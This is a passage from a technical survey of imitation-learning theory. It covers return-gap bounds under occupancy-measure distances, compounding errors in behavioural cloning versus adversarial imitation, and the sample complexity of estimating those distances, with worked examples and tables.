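| Every value between 0 and 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Identity kernel, norm at most 1 | 0.256 | 1 | 2.56 |
| 1-Lipschitz, d = 0.1 | 0.038 | 10 | 3.8 |

The total variation bound exceeds 1.8 because it must also hold for a reward function that rewards taking a1 in s0. The Wasserstein bound is looser still. The reward changes by 1 between s1 and s2, which are 0.1 apart, so it is 10-Lipschitz and the bound multiplies the whole distance by 10. The part of the distance from s1 and s2 then contributes 1.8, and the part from the actions in s0 contributes another 2.0, although the reward is the same for both actions.

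The inequality can fail under Xu and colleagues' weaker condition, in which F must contain the zero function but need not contain the negative of each critic. Suppose F contains only the zero function and a critic that is 0 in s1 and 1 everywhere else. The reward is 1 minus this critic, so the coefficient is 1. The critic averages 0.1 under the expert and 0.28 under the learner, so the distance from expert to learner is 0. The inequality would then bound the return gap by 0, but the gap is 1.8.

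### Why small action errors add up

Behavioural cloning controls the action error, meaning the total variation between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that for rewards between 0 and 1 becomes

return gap ≤ action error / (1−γ)²

In the example this is 0.02 × 100 = 2.0.

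The second factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from what happens after a mistake. Let the expert act for the first k steps of a run and the learner take over afterwards. With k = 0 the return is the learner's, and as k grows it approaches the expert's. Moving the handover one step later changes who chooses a single action, after which the learner acts as before. Adding up the effects of all these changes gives the performance-difference formula:

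return gap = 1/(1−γ) · average over the expert's states of ( E_expert[Q(s,a)] − E_learner[Q(s,a)] )

Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the learner's policy from then on. The two averages inside the brackets are over the expert's and the learner's choice of action. In s0, Q is 9 for a1 and 0 for a2, so the expert's average is 9 and the learner's is 7.2, a difference of 1.8. The expert spends 0.1 of its time in s0, so the formula gives 10 × 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.8.

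The factor in front reflects the number of steps at which a mistake can happen. Each mistake can lose all later reward, so Q can be as large as 1/(1−γ). The occupancy measure already includes the time spent in bad states after a mistake, so an inequality based on it needs only the per-step reward.

The 2019 proof reaches the same bound by first bounding the shift in the distribution over states. An action error of 0.02 can shift that distribution by at most 0.02 × γ/(1−γ) = 0.18. Adding the action error gives 0.20, and multiplying by the effective horizon gives 2.0. In the example, 0.18 and 0.20 are exact.

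The two bounds change differently with the horizon. In the table, either the action error or the total variation between occupancy measures is fixed at 0.001, and the learner takes a2 as often as needed to produce that value.

| γ | Expert's return | Return gap, action error 0.001 | Return gap, total variation 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.9 | 0.099 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 999 | 0.999 |

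If the action error is fixed, making the horizon ten times longer multiplies the gap by about 100. At γ = 0.999 the learner can take a2 every time and still have an action error of only 0.001, because the expert spends so little time in s0. If the total variation is fixed, the gap grows in proportion to the horizon and stays at 0.1% of the expert's return.

But the two columns start from different quantities. At γ = 0.999, a learner with a total variation of 0.001 has an action error of one in a million. Long tasks remain hard despite the linear bound, because the same distance is harder to reach as the task gets longer.

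### The version for f-divergences

Xu and colleagues' 2020 paper also covers f-divergences, by way of total variation. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an exact divergence between the occupancy measures, the bounds are

return gap ≤ √(KL/2) / (1−γ), for KL in either direction

return gap ≤ √(2·JS) / (1−γ)

In the example, these inequalities give bounds of 3.3 for KL from expert to learner and 3.9 for JS. KL in the other direction is infinite, so it gives no bound. The inequalities need no critic class and hold for any reward in the range, but the square root makes them loose when the divergence is small. If the learner takes a2 only 1% of the time, the return gap is 0.09, the total variation bound is 0.10 and the KL bound is 0.71. A classifier of limited size also underestimates the true divergence, so putting its estimate into the formula can give a bound that is too low.

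For cloning, Xu and colleagues give a KL version in which the gap is at most a constant times √ε/(1−γ)², where ε is the average KL divergence between the expert's and learner's action probabilities. They argue that the quadratic dependence on 1/(1−γ) is unavoidable, using an example in which the expert takes a1 90% of the time and the learner takes it 85% of the time. The example supports this claim for the total variation version but not for the KL version. Because ε shrinks as the horizon grows, their KL bound grows like 1/(1−γ)^1.5 in this example, while the gap grows only like 1/(1−γ).

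A different argument gives a tighter bound. If each run stops with probability 1−γ after every step, its last state-action pair is a draw from the occupancy measure, and the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's stopped runs is ε/(1−γ). Keeping only the last pair cannot increase the divergence, so the gap in return is at most √(ε/2)/(1−γ)^1.5. In the example, where ε is 0.022, this bound is 3.3, while the quadratic bound with the same constant is 10.6, which is more than the expert's whole return.

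### An experiment with three demonstrations

To test the dependence on the horizon, Xu and colleagues compared several methods with γ at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. They kept the robots, the three expert runs and the amount of practice the same as in their tests of the gradient penalty. The table gives the learner's discounted return as a share of the expert's, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Method | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
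|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Cloning | 38% | 27% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | GAIL | 18% | 49% | 81% |
| HalfCheetah | Wasserstein GAIL | −20% | 62% | 65% |
| Hopper | Cloning | 99% | 56% | 18% |
| Hopper | GAIL | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Hopper | Wasserstein GAIL | 104% | 65% | 53% |
| Walker2d | Cloning | 105% | 71% | 32% |
| Walker2d | GAIL | 99% | 98% | 92% |
| Walker2d | Wasserstein GAIL | 182% | 72% | 50% |

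Cloning's share falls as the horizon grows on all three robots, while GAIL's stays roughly level on two and rises on the third. This is consistent with the bounds, but the growth rates fit them less well. Over runs of 1,000 steps, the total discount weight rises about 6-fold between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, so the gap would grow about 6-fold if it were linear in that weight and about 40-fold if it were quadratic. Cloning's gap grew 10-fold, 15-fold and 21-fold on the three robots. GAIL's grew 3-fold, 4-fold and 30-fold, though the 30-fold increase started from a very small gap.

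Wasserstein GAIL, whose objective is closer to an IPM than GAIL's, did worse on Hopper and Walker2d as the horizon grew. The version of Abbeel and Ng's method tested reached 84% on Hopper at γ = 0.999 but 33% on Walker2d, and its return on HalfCheetah was negative. These results don't contradict the inequality, which bounds the performance gap only in terms of the distance that training reaches. Xu and colleagues did not report those distances, so their experiment compares the methods but doesn't test the inequality.

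### Matching rewards or action values

Swamy and colleagues' 2021 paper on moment matching classifies imitation methods by what the critic represents. A moment is the average of a critic, and matching moments means minimising an IPM. The critic can represent the reward of one step, as in adversarial imitation, or an action value, the Q in the performance-difference formula. Using the learner's Q means comparing actions in the expert's states, which the demonstrations already supply. The formula also works with the expert's Q and the learner's states, but this requires asking the expert what it would do in each state the learner reaches.

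Here a run has T steps, and ε is the largest average difference per step that any critic can still detect, with all critics rescaled to the same range.

| Critic stands for | Practice in the environment | Questions to the expert | Return gap at most of order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | No | εT | GAIL |
| Learner's action value | No | No | εT² | Cloning |
| Expert's action value | Yes | Yes | εHT | DAgger |

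Swamy and colleagues constructed tasks that reach the first two bounds, up to constants, so no algorithm that sees only the expert's states can avoid the T².

Their own algorithms cover all three rows. AdRIL, the one for rewards, computes a kernel critic in closed form. On simulated robots it outperformed GAIL in every environment, and on HalfCheetah it needed far less expert data than behavioral cloning. Cloning recovered the expert's performance with enough data, so early mistakes probably have only mild consequences in these tasks.

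A toy drone task shows why the choice of moments matters. The expert flies around trees on either side, so DAgger, which learns the average of the expert's actions, flies into the first tree. The learner gets through the forest when the critics measure only whether it swerves, in either direction.

### Recoverability

The H in the last row of the table is the recoverability constant. It is an upper limit on how much the return can change if any other action replaces the expert's for one step and the expert then continues as normal. The limit must hold in every state and for every reward in the class, so it depends on the critics as well as the expert.

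In the three-state example, taking a1 in s0 is worth 9 to the expert and taking a2 is worth 0, so H is about 9, nearly the whole effective horizon. If s2 also had an action leading to s1, and the expert would take it, then taking a2 in s0 would lose only one step of reward. It would be worth 8.1, compared with 9 for a1, and H would fall to about 0.9. With γ = 0.99, H would be 0.99 with the added action and 99 without it.

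When H stays near 1, DAgger's bound is linear in the length of the task. A learner that lands in s2 can ask the expert what to do there and learn to step back. Cloning does not benefit directly, because the expert never visits s2, so the demonstrations don't show how to leave it. A clone could stay there for the rest of the run and lose as much as before.

If mistakes are permanent, no kind of feedback stops errors from compounding. Swamy and colleagues give an example in which one wrong choice takes the learner out of a safe state permanently. A learner that errs once in 1,000 steps on average spends about 368 steps of a 1,000-step run in the bad state and loses 37% of the reward. To keep the loss to 1%, it can err only about once in 50,000 steps. The linear bound for reward matching still holds here, but keeping the matching error small requires an action error that shrinks as the run gets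 longer.

Recoverability also matters when the learner sees less than the expert. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole run. The expert knows which one, while the learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull. A learner trained without practice often picks a lever at random and repeats it for all 2,000 steps, because it treats its own earlier pulls as the expert's. It is then right in about one run in five. A learner that trains on its own runs relies on the feedback instead of its past pulls, and matches the expert wherever the feedback carries any information. The proof of the general result assumes that the learner can recover from early mistakes.

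Whether cloning's errors compound in practice may depend on whether the learner can represent the expert. In tasks where the learner observes only part of the state, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that cloning depends strongly on the horizon and DAgger less so. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the learner could copy the expert, so the 2025 paper suggests that the compounding comes more from the learner's inability to represent the expert than from a shortage of data.

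### Where the inequality gives no protection

If the reward lies outside the span of the critics, no coefficient exists and a distance of zero is compatible with any return gap. This happens with the critic whose only input is a flag for s0. If some weighted sum of critics is within η of the reward everywhere, the bound still holds with an extra term of 2η/(1−γ). For the s0 flag, the best fit misses the reward by ½, so the extra term is 10, which exceeds the largest possible return of 9. Even a misfit of 0.05 adds 1.0.

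The coefficient can also be finite but too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose a robot loses one unit of reward if it comes within a millimetre of an obstacle. The reward changes by 1 over a millimetre or less, so its slope is at least 1,000 per metre. A Wasserstein distance of one centimetre then gives a bound of at least 10, even before multiplying by the effective horizon. Since the reward is unknown, the designer can't compute the coefficient and has to assume a value.

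Total variation avoids the coefficient but fails for continuous actions. When the robot arm stops a millimetre from the expert's point, total variation is 1, so the bounds allow the largest possible gap. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* gives this as a reason why results for discrete actions are poorly suited to continuous control. It also cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent errors from growing exponentially in continuous control.

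A small distance is stronger evidence of a good policy than a large distance is of a bad one. If s2 gave as much reward as s1, the total variation in the example would still be 0.20, but the return gap would be zero. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) stresses that a learner can match the demonstrator's reward without matching its distribution. This favours a narrow critic class when the designer knows something about the reward. If every critic treats the two sides of a tree alike, a car that always passes on the left is at an IPM of zero from an expert that uses both sides. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the corresponding point for whole runs, that training against a class containing the reward controls the return gap without the learner having to reproduce the expert's distribution over runs.

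All these bounds take a small distance as given, but training may not reach one. A robot whose motor slips, so that it can take a1 at most 95% of the time, has a total variation of at least 0.05 from the expert, so the bound cannot fall below 0.5. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) still assumes that the true reward lies in the class, but it allows an expert that the learner cannot copy and seeks a policy that does well under every reward in the class. Even when the learner could copy the expert exactly, poor optimisation can leave the distance well above the minimum. For this reason, Xu and colleagues claim only that GAIL's return gap grows more slowly with the horizon than cloning's if training succeeds, not that GAIL is better overall.

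## Estimating the distance from a finite sample

The guarantees in the previous section depend on the distance between two occupancy measures, but training can only use the distance between two batches of state-action pairs. The difference between these distances is the estimation error. The expert's batch is normally the larger source of error because the expert's recordings are fixed, while the learner can usually collect more runs.

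The usual estimate, called the plug-in estimate, replaces each distribution with one that puts equal weight on every sampled pair. For an IPM it is too high on average, because the critics also respond to chance differences between the samples. The size of this bias depends on the critic class.

### Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein in high dimensions

Arora and colleagues worked out an extreme case in which μ is a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each, so that a typical draw lies at distance 1 from the centre. Let μ̂ put equal weight on m draws from μ. If m grows only polynomially with d, the JS divergence between μ and μ̂ is log 2, its maximum, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is at least 1.1.

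The JS divergence between μ and μ̂ is log 2, its maximum, because the two do not overlap. Adding noise hardly helps, since the divergence between two separate samples stays within 1/m of log 2 when they are blurred with Gaussian noise much narrower than the data.

Two independent draws from μ are usually about 1.41 apart, and the chance that they fall within 1.2 of each other shrinks exponentially with d. With d = 1,000 and a million samples, a fresh draw has less than a 3 in 100,000 chance of landing within 1.2 of any of them. Transporting μ onto the samples therefore moves nearly all the mass at least 1.2. A single point at the centre is closer to μ in Wasserstein distance than the million samples are, because its distance from μ is at most 1.

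These distances penalise a perfect learner and also reward memorising. A learner that replayed the m recorded points would have an estimated distance near zero, although its true Wasserstein distance from μ is above 1.

### Why a limited critic class needs less data

For neural critics the same paper has a positive result. Suppose the critics have p parameters and outputs between 0 and 1, and let L be the most that an output can change per unit change in the parameters. The plug-in distance is then within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), once each sample has

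m ≥ c · p · log(Lp/ε) / ε²

pairs, where c is a universal constant. The dimension of the data does not appear, except through the number of weights in the first layer.

The proof replaces the infinite class of critics with a finite one. Let ε = 0.1 and L = 1, and let the parameters lie in a ball of radius 1.

1. Choose a finite set of critics such that every critic in the class has parameters within ε/8 of some member. At most 161^p members are enough.
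2. For any one member, the average over m samples misses the true average by more than ε/4 with probability at most 2·exp(−mε²/8).
3. Add up these probabilities over the whole set. The total is small once mε²/8 exceeds p·log 161, which makes the required m proportional to p.
4. Any other critic differs from its nearest member by at most ε/8 on every input. Its sample average is therefore off by at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2.

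The same argument for the second distribution brings the total to ε.

A critic with 23 inputs and two hidden layers of 300 units has p ≈ 100,000 parameters. For ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 10 million pairs. With the logarithm, this rises to about 138 million if c = 1, or about 490 million with the constants from the steps above. Imitation experiments often use a single run of 1,000 steps, which gives 1,000 pairs.

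The theorem allows a trainer to reuse the expert's recordings in every round, as adversarial imitation does. The argument for the expert's sample covers all critics at once and does not involve the learner, so it still holds after the learner has adapted to that sample. Only the learner's batches have to be sampled anew each round. Arora and colleagues extend the theorem to K rounds provided log K is at most p, which is no restriction in practice for a network of this size.

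### Rademacher complexity

Counting parameters treats a network with tiny weights like one with large weights. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each of n samples, and look for the critic whose outputs agree best with the signs:

R_n(F) = E[ sup over f in F of | (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) | ]

Suppose F contains every function with values between −1 and 1. In a continuous state space no two samples coincide, so some critic matches every random sign and R_n is 1 for any n. The plug-in estimate of total variation is therefore useless there. In the three-state example, the expert visits only two state-action pairs. A critic must give all samples of the same pair the same value, so most of the signs cancel, and R_n is about 0.10 with 100 samples.

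Symmetrisation links R_n to estimation. It replaces the true average of f with its average over a second, imaginary sample. Swapping a point in the real sample with its partner in the imaginary one flips the sign of that term but leaves the expected error unchanged, so random signs can be inserted. The expected error for one distribution is then at most 2R_n. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) gives this argument and a concentration inequality, which shows that the error rarely rises far above its expectation. The inequality requires the critics to be bounded or their outputs to have light tails.

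Sriperumbudur and colleagues combine the two steps into a bound for any IPM. If no critic exceeds ν in absolute value, then with probability at least 1−δ the error for samples of size n and m is at most

2R_n + 2R_m + ν · √(18 log(4/δ)) · (1/√n + 1/√m)

For the MMD, the largest value a critic can attain in R_n is the norm of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ k(xᵢ,·). Squaring this norm and averaging over the signs removes the cross terms and leaves (1/n²) Σᵢ k(xᵢ,xᵢ). If the kernel never exceeds 1, R_n is therefore at most 1/√n in any dimension.

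### Bounds that use the size of the weights

For ReLU networks without bias terms there is a bound that ignores the number of neurons. Let Mᵢ be the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer i's weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), let Γ be the largest length of an input, and let the network have L layers. Then

R_n ≤ Γ · M₁ · M₂ ⋯ M_L · (√(2L log 2) + 1) / √n

Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, used this to bound the error of the neural network distance, and criticised the parameter-count bound as loose. For a three-layer network with all the norms and Γ equal to 1, their bound guarantees with 95% confidence an error of at most 0.1 from about 29,000 pairs in each sample, thousands of times fewer than the parameter-count bound requires.

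The comparison is too favourable to the newer bound, because a Frobenius norm of 1 is a severe limit that spectral normalisation does not impose. A 300-by-300 matrix with spectral norm 1 can have a Frobenius norm of √300, or about 17. For the critic above, with 23 inputs, the product of the three norms can reach √23 × √300 ≈ 83, which raises the requirement to about 200 million pairs, no better than counting parameters. Which bound is tighter depends on whether the weights of the trained critic stretch a few directions or many.

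Ji and Liang also proved a lower bound that applies to every possible estimator. They choose two situations that are hard to tell apart from samples. In one, both distributions are the same. In the other, their means differ by an amount of order 1/√n, so the true distance is above zero. An estimator that is accurate in one situation is often wrong in the other. For bounded inputs, any estimator has, for some pair of distributions, at least a 1 in 4 chance of an error of

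0.17 · Γ · M₁ · M₂ ⋯ M_L / √n

or more, when the samples have equal size. The upper and lower bounds agree in the sample size and in the weight norms, so no other estimator can improve on the plug-in distance by more than a factor that depends on depth and constants. That factor is not small. With norms of 1, the lower bound rules out an error below 0.1 only for samples of two pairs or fewer, against the 29,000 that the upper bound needs.

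Part of the gap is a factor of √L. Another bound does not depend on the depth L, but it falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

### How the critic class sets the rate

The Wasserstein-1 distance does not have this n^(−1/2) rate in high dimensions. If n points fill a d-dimensional cube evenly, the gaps between them are of order n^(−1/d), and most of the cube's mass must move a distance of that order to reach a point. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, credit Dudley with proving that this rate is exact when d is above 2 and the distribution has a density on a bounded region.

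*How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions* (Liang, 2021) relates the error in learning a distribution to the smoothness of the critics. If the critics have β derivatives of limited size and the distribution need not be smooth, the best worst-case error from n samples in d dimensions is of order n^(−β/d) when β is below d/2 and n^(−1/2) when β is above it. Wasserstein distance corresponds to β = 1 and total variation to β = 0.

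| Critic class | Error from n independent pairs | Data needed to halve it, d = 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit ball of a bounded kernel (MMD) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Neural networks with bounded weights | n^(−1/2) × a complexity term | 4 times |
| Five bounded derivatives | n^(−5/d) | 24 times |
| 1-Lipschitz functions (Wasserstein-1) | n^(−1/d) | 8.4 million times |
| All bounded functions (total variation) | no improvement | impossible |

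The simulated robot HalfCheetah has 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, 23 in all. Halving the Wasserstein error requires 2²³, or about 8.4 million, times as much data, so 1,000 state-action pairs would have to grow to 8.4 billion. At 20 steps a second, collecting them would take about 13 years.

If the density also has one bounded derivative, an estimator that smooths the recordings improves the exponent from 1/23 to 2/25, and halving the error then takes about 5,800 times the data. Tengyuan Liang notes from his own follow-up work that when the smoothness β is below d/2, estimating the distance between two unknown distributions is nearly as hard as learning the distributions themselves.

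These are worst cases, and robot data are probably much easier. Weed and Bach showed that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which they define by how many small balls it takes to cover nearly all of the probability. A robot running with a steady gait traces nearly a loop through its 23 dimensions, and noise in its movements spreads the data a small distance around the loop in every direction. Weed and Bach proved that such data can converge quickly while n is small and much more slowly later. With one demonstration, the error from sampling the loop may well matter more than the noise around it. *Minimax Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) also finds faster rates for data on low-dimensional curved surfaces.

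The dimension-free rate of the MMD is a limited advantage because the distance itself can shrink as the dimension grows. Sriperumbudur and colleagues give an exact formula for two Gaussians whose means differ by 1 in every coordinate, with variance 2 and a Gaussian kernel of width 1. The MMD is 0.29 in one dimension and 0.00013 in 23 dimensions. A linear rule would still classify about 95% of draws correctly in 23 dimensions, but the plug-in estimate of the MMD from 250 draws of each distribution would be about 0.09 even if the distributions were identical. An unbiased version of the estimator removes most of this offset. A wider kernel would also help, though the designer has to choose it before seeing much data.

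### Distances that try to keep the fast rate

Several recent papers look for distances that detect as much as Wasserstein does but need less data. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) uses IPMs to test causal models and faces the usual trade-off between sensitivity and data. Its Lipschitz critics detect differences in shape that comparing averages would miss, but in high dimensions they need much more data than its kernel critics.

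One approach is to blur both distributions with Gaussian noise before comparing them. *Limit Distribution Theory for the Smooth 1-Wasserstein Distance with Applications* (2021) obtains the n^(−1/2) rate this way in every dimension. Dimension still affects the error through the width of the noise, since narrow noise barely changes the distributions.

Slicing projects the data onto many random directions, solves the easy problem of computing the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance along each, and averages the results. *Sliced Orlicz-Wasserstein* (2026) proves that for a generalised version on bounded data, the plug-in estimate has the best possible rate, which scales with n as n^(−1/2) in any fixed dimension. *Minimax Rates for Estimating Powered Sliced Wasserstein Functionals* (2026) covers heavy-tailed data. At one borderline level of tail weight, the plug-in error is larger than n^(−1/2)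 by a factor of √(log n), even when the two distributions are the same.

Another family of distances uses a very small neural critic. *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* (2025) uses critics with a single neuron and obtains an n^(−1/2) rate for a causal-effect estimate based on the distance. *A nonparametric two-sample test using a parametric integral probability metric* (2026) makes the neuron's slope for negative inputs an adjustable parameter. This distance is zero only when the distributions are equal and is at most twice the plain ReLU version, so its sampling behaviour is similar. With 23 inputs such a critic has about 25 parameters, so p/ε² for ε = 0.1 is 2,500 instead of 10 million.

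The 2026 paper proves that the single-neuron distance controls an IPM over a much larger class of smooth functions. But by the bound of Zhang and colleagues, a small single-neuron distance in 23 dimensions guarantees very little about a Lipschitz reward. So although the smaller critic class reduces the sampling error in high dimensions, the resulting distance is harder to interpret.

### Pairs from the same run are not independent

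All the rates so far assume independent samples. But consecutive pairs in a demonstration are nearly identical, because a robot's joints barely move in a twentieth of a second. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the R-distance, proved a generalisation theorem for imitation that allows for this dependence.

They assume that the expert's run is stationary, meaning that the distribution over pairs is the same at every step, and that the run forgets its past exponentially fast. In symbols, the dependence between pairs k steps apart is at most β₀·exp(−β₁k^α) for positive constants β₀, β₁ and α. The proof then cuts each run into blocks:

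1. Make the blocks long enough that the end of one has almost no influence on the start of the next but one. The length is about ζ = (log(β₀T/δ)/β₁)^(1/α), where T is the length of a run and δ the chance of failure.
2. Separate the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones. If the average over the whole run is off by ε, the average over at least one of the two groups is off by ε or more.
3. Within a group, a full block separates each block from its neighbour. Treat the blocks as independent and pay for the approximation with a small addition to the probability of failure.
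4. Apply the Rademacher argument with each block as a single observation.

With n runs, the result resembles the independent case with nT/ζ observations in place of nT. The learner's true distance from the expert exceeds that of the best available policy by at most a term of order

B · √(log N) / √(nT/ζ)

plus a similar term for the confidence level and whatever error the optimisation leaves. B is the largest value of a critic, and N is the number of critics needed to approximate the whole class to within √(ζ/nT).

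Suppose the dependence falls by a factor of e every ten steps, so that β₁ = 0.1, and take β₀ = α = 1 and δ = 0.05. For a run of 1,000 steps, ζ is then about 99, so the run counts as about ten independent observations. Chen and colleagues recorded 500 runs for each of their experiments, which would count as about 5,000 independent observations if each run had 1,000 steps. The dependence between steps also helps explain why researchers can thin demonstrations to one pair in 20 without much harm, as in many of the experiments described earlier.

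For neural critics whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1, log N is roughly the number of weights times a logarithmic factor. With three layers of 300 units and ten observations, the bound is above 160, even though the distance cannot exceed 2.

The assumption of forgetting fails in the three-state example because a run that enters s1 or s2 stays there. An estimate of the learner's occupancy of s2 from n runs has a standard error of 0.36/√n, however long the runs are, so reducing it to 0.018 takes 400 runs.

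Discounting also limits how much a single run can contribute to the estimate, a problem that the average-reward setting of Chen and colleagues avoids. Estimators of a discounted occupancy measure weight the pair at step t by γ^t. Even if every step were independent, an infinitely long run would give only as much information as (1+γ)/(1−γ) equally weighted pairs, which is 19 for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99. Implementations that drop the weights use the whole run, but they estimate a different distribution, in which late steps count as much as early ones.

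### What a loose bound can still explain

With 1,000 independent pairs and 100,000 parameters, √(p/n) is 10. The distance lies between 0 and 1, so the bound gives no information about it. Imitation from one run may still succeed, because the theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The theorems cover every distribution and every critic in the class, including critics that a few gradient steps from small random weights would never reach.

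The bounds are more useful for comparing choices than for predicting an error. They explain why a penalised neural critic can be trained on data far too sparse for estimating the exact Wasserstein distance, and why reusing the expert's recordings in every round is not in itself a mistake. They also lead to different predictions that experiments can test. If the number of parameters matters, removing layers should help, and if the size of the weights matters, limiting the critic's slope should help. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the penalty helped and depth made no clear difference. This fits the second account better, though the tests cannot rule out that the penalty helped by making the reward smoother.

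Estimation error alone does not determine whether imitation works. PWIL succeeded on Humanoid with one demonstration, even though Wasserstein estimates converge slowly. Training needs only the ranking of policies, which stays the same if the error adds an equal amount to every policy's measured distance. The policy also has to act in the environment, so it often cannot reproduce the demonstrations exactly. Neither point is a theorem about neural critics, and in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a policy could replay the demonstration exactly.

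Held-out data give a much tighter lower bound on the distance. If a trained critic has outputs between 0 and 1 and is tested on 1,000 independent expert pairs it never saw, its average on them is within 0.043 of its true expert average with 95% confidence. This holds for a network of any size, because the critic was fixed before the test. With enough runs of the learner to estimate the critic's average on its pairs too, the gap between the two averages, minus the sampling error, gives the lower bound. The test cannot show that the distance is small, because another critic in the class may have a larger gap, and ruling that out requires a bound over the whole class.

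## How many expert demonstrations are needed, compared with behavioural cloning

Expert runs are usually scarcer than practice runs in imitation learning, because a person has to produce them, while a simulator can easily generate practice runs. A fair comparison therefore counts both the expert runs, N, and the practice runs, K, that each method needs to bring the return gap below some ε. Most theorists assume a fixed run length H and no discounting, so H takes the place of the effective horizon.

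The meaning of ε in these results depends on how the reward is scaled. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the return can reach H. If the total reward is at most 1, ε is a fraction of the best possible return and corresponds to a gap of Hε on the per-step scale.

The return-gap inequality and the bounds for cloning take the error as given, so they don't bound the number of demonstrations needed to reach it. In the three-state example, a single run shows the expert taking a1 in s0, the only state where the choice matters. A clone that copies this action performs perfectly, however long the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) notes that one demonstration also solves the task Ross and Bagnell built to show cloning's quadratic growth in error. The number of demonstrations matters only when the expert faces states that the recordings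 can miss.

### Learning the right action in a state that nobody demonstrated

Suppose the example has two starting states, s0 and s0′, each with probability ½. In both, a1 leads to s1 and a2 leads to s2. The expert always takes a1, but the only recording starts in s0, so behavioural cloning has no data on what to do in s0′. If the cloned policy takes each action half the time there, it loses the return of 9 in a quarter of its runs on average, and its expected return is 2.25 below the expert's.

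A learner that matches occupancy measures does better than behavioural cloning, provided it knows the transition probabilities or can interact with the environment enough to learn them. Suppose it takes action a1 in state s0, and takes a1 in state s0′ with probability x.

| State and action | Expert, estimated from one run | Learner | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, a1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
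| s0′, a1 | 0 | 0.05x | 0.05x |
| s0′, a2 | 0 | 0.05(1−x) | 0.05(1−x) |
| s1 | 0.9 | 0.45 + 0.45x | 0.45(1−x) |
| s2 | 0 | 0.45(1−x) | 0.45(1−x) |

The differences add up to 0.10 + 0.9(1−x), which is smallest at x = 1. The two rows for s0′ add up to 0.05 whatever the learner does there, so they don't help the learner choose an action. The rows for s1 and s2 do, because the recording contains plenty of s1 and no s2. The learner recovers the expert's policy exactly, even though the estimate of the expert's distribution is badly wrong because it leaves out half of the starting states.

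Xu and colleagues (2022) proved a general version for a method they call TV-AIL, which minimises the summed absolute difference between the two distributions at every time step. Their theorem covers tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, in which some states are good and the others bad. From a good state, the expert's action can lead to any good state, and every other action leads to a bad one. A run that enters a bad state never returns to a good one. Their motivating examples were walking robots, which fall after a wrong movement, and Atari games such as Pong, where a wrong move ends the game.

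The proof works backwards from the end of the run. At each step, the expert's action is among the best choices for matching that step, and it is the only best choice for matching the later ones. The learner therefore copies the expert at every step except possibly the last, where there are no later steps to match. The learner can lose at most 1 in return at a single step, so the return gap is of order min(1, √(|S|/N)) for any H.

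Xu and colleagues tested this on a task with 19 good states and one bad one, using a single expert demonstration of 1,000 steps. TV-AIL lost 0.71 of a possible return of 1,000, and behavioural cloning lost 998.87. The error in the estimated expert distribution, summed over the steps, was 1,895 out of a possible 2,000. The usual argument bounds the return gap by twice this error, which is more than the possible return, so it gives no useful guarantee here.

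The comparison is hard on cloning, though. The clone fitted a separate policy for each time step, so one recording showed it one state per step, but the expert's action was the same at every step. A clone with one policy for the whole run would almost certainly have seen all 19 good states within 1,000 steps, and would have matched the expert. The simulated robot Hopper is a fairer test, since a neural policy normally serves every step. These are the return gaps with one recording, averaged over five experiments:

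| Length of run | Cloning | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 571 | −5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

A negative gap means the learner did slightly better than the expert. Behavioural cloning works on short runs but fails on long ones, while TV-AIL's performance hardly changes with run length.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the transitions, and its simplest form also assumes exact optimisation. With an optimisation error e, the bound grows by 8e/c, where c is the smallest chance of getting from one good state to another. With 19 good states, c is at most 1/19, so the bound grows by at least 152e. Gradient training did much better than this in the experiments, and Xu and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

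### Where matching loses to cloning

The argument for s0′ depends on s0′ leading to states in the recording. If it led instead to its own pair of states, s1′ and s2′, the recording would contain neither. The matching learner would be penalised equally for time in either state, so x would drop out of the sum and it would have to guess, as the clone does.

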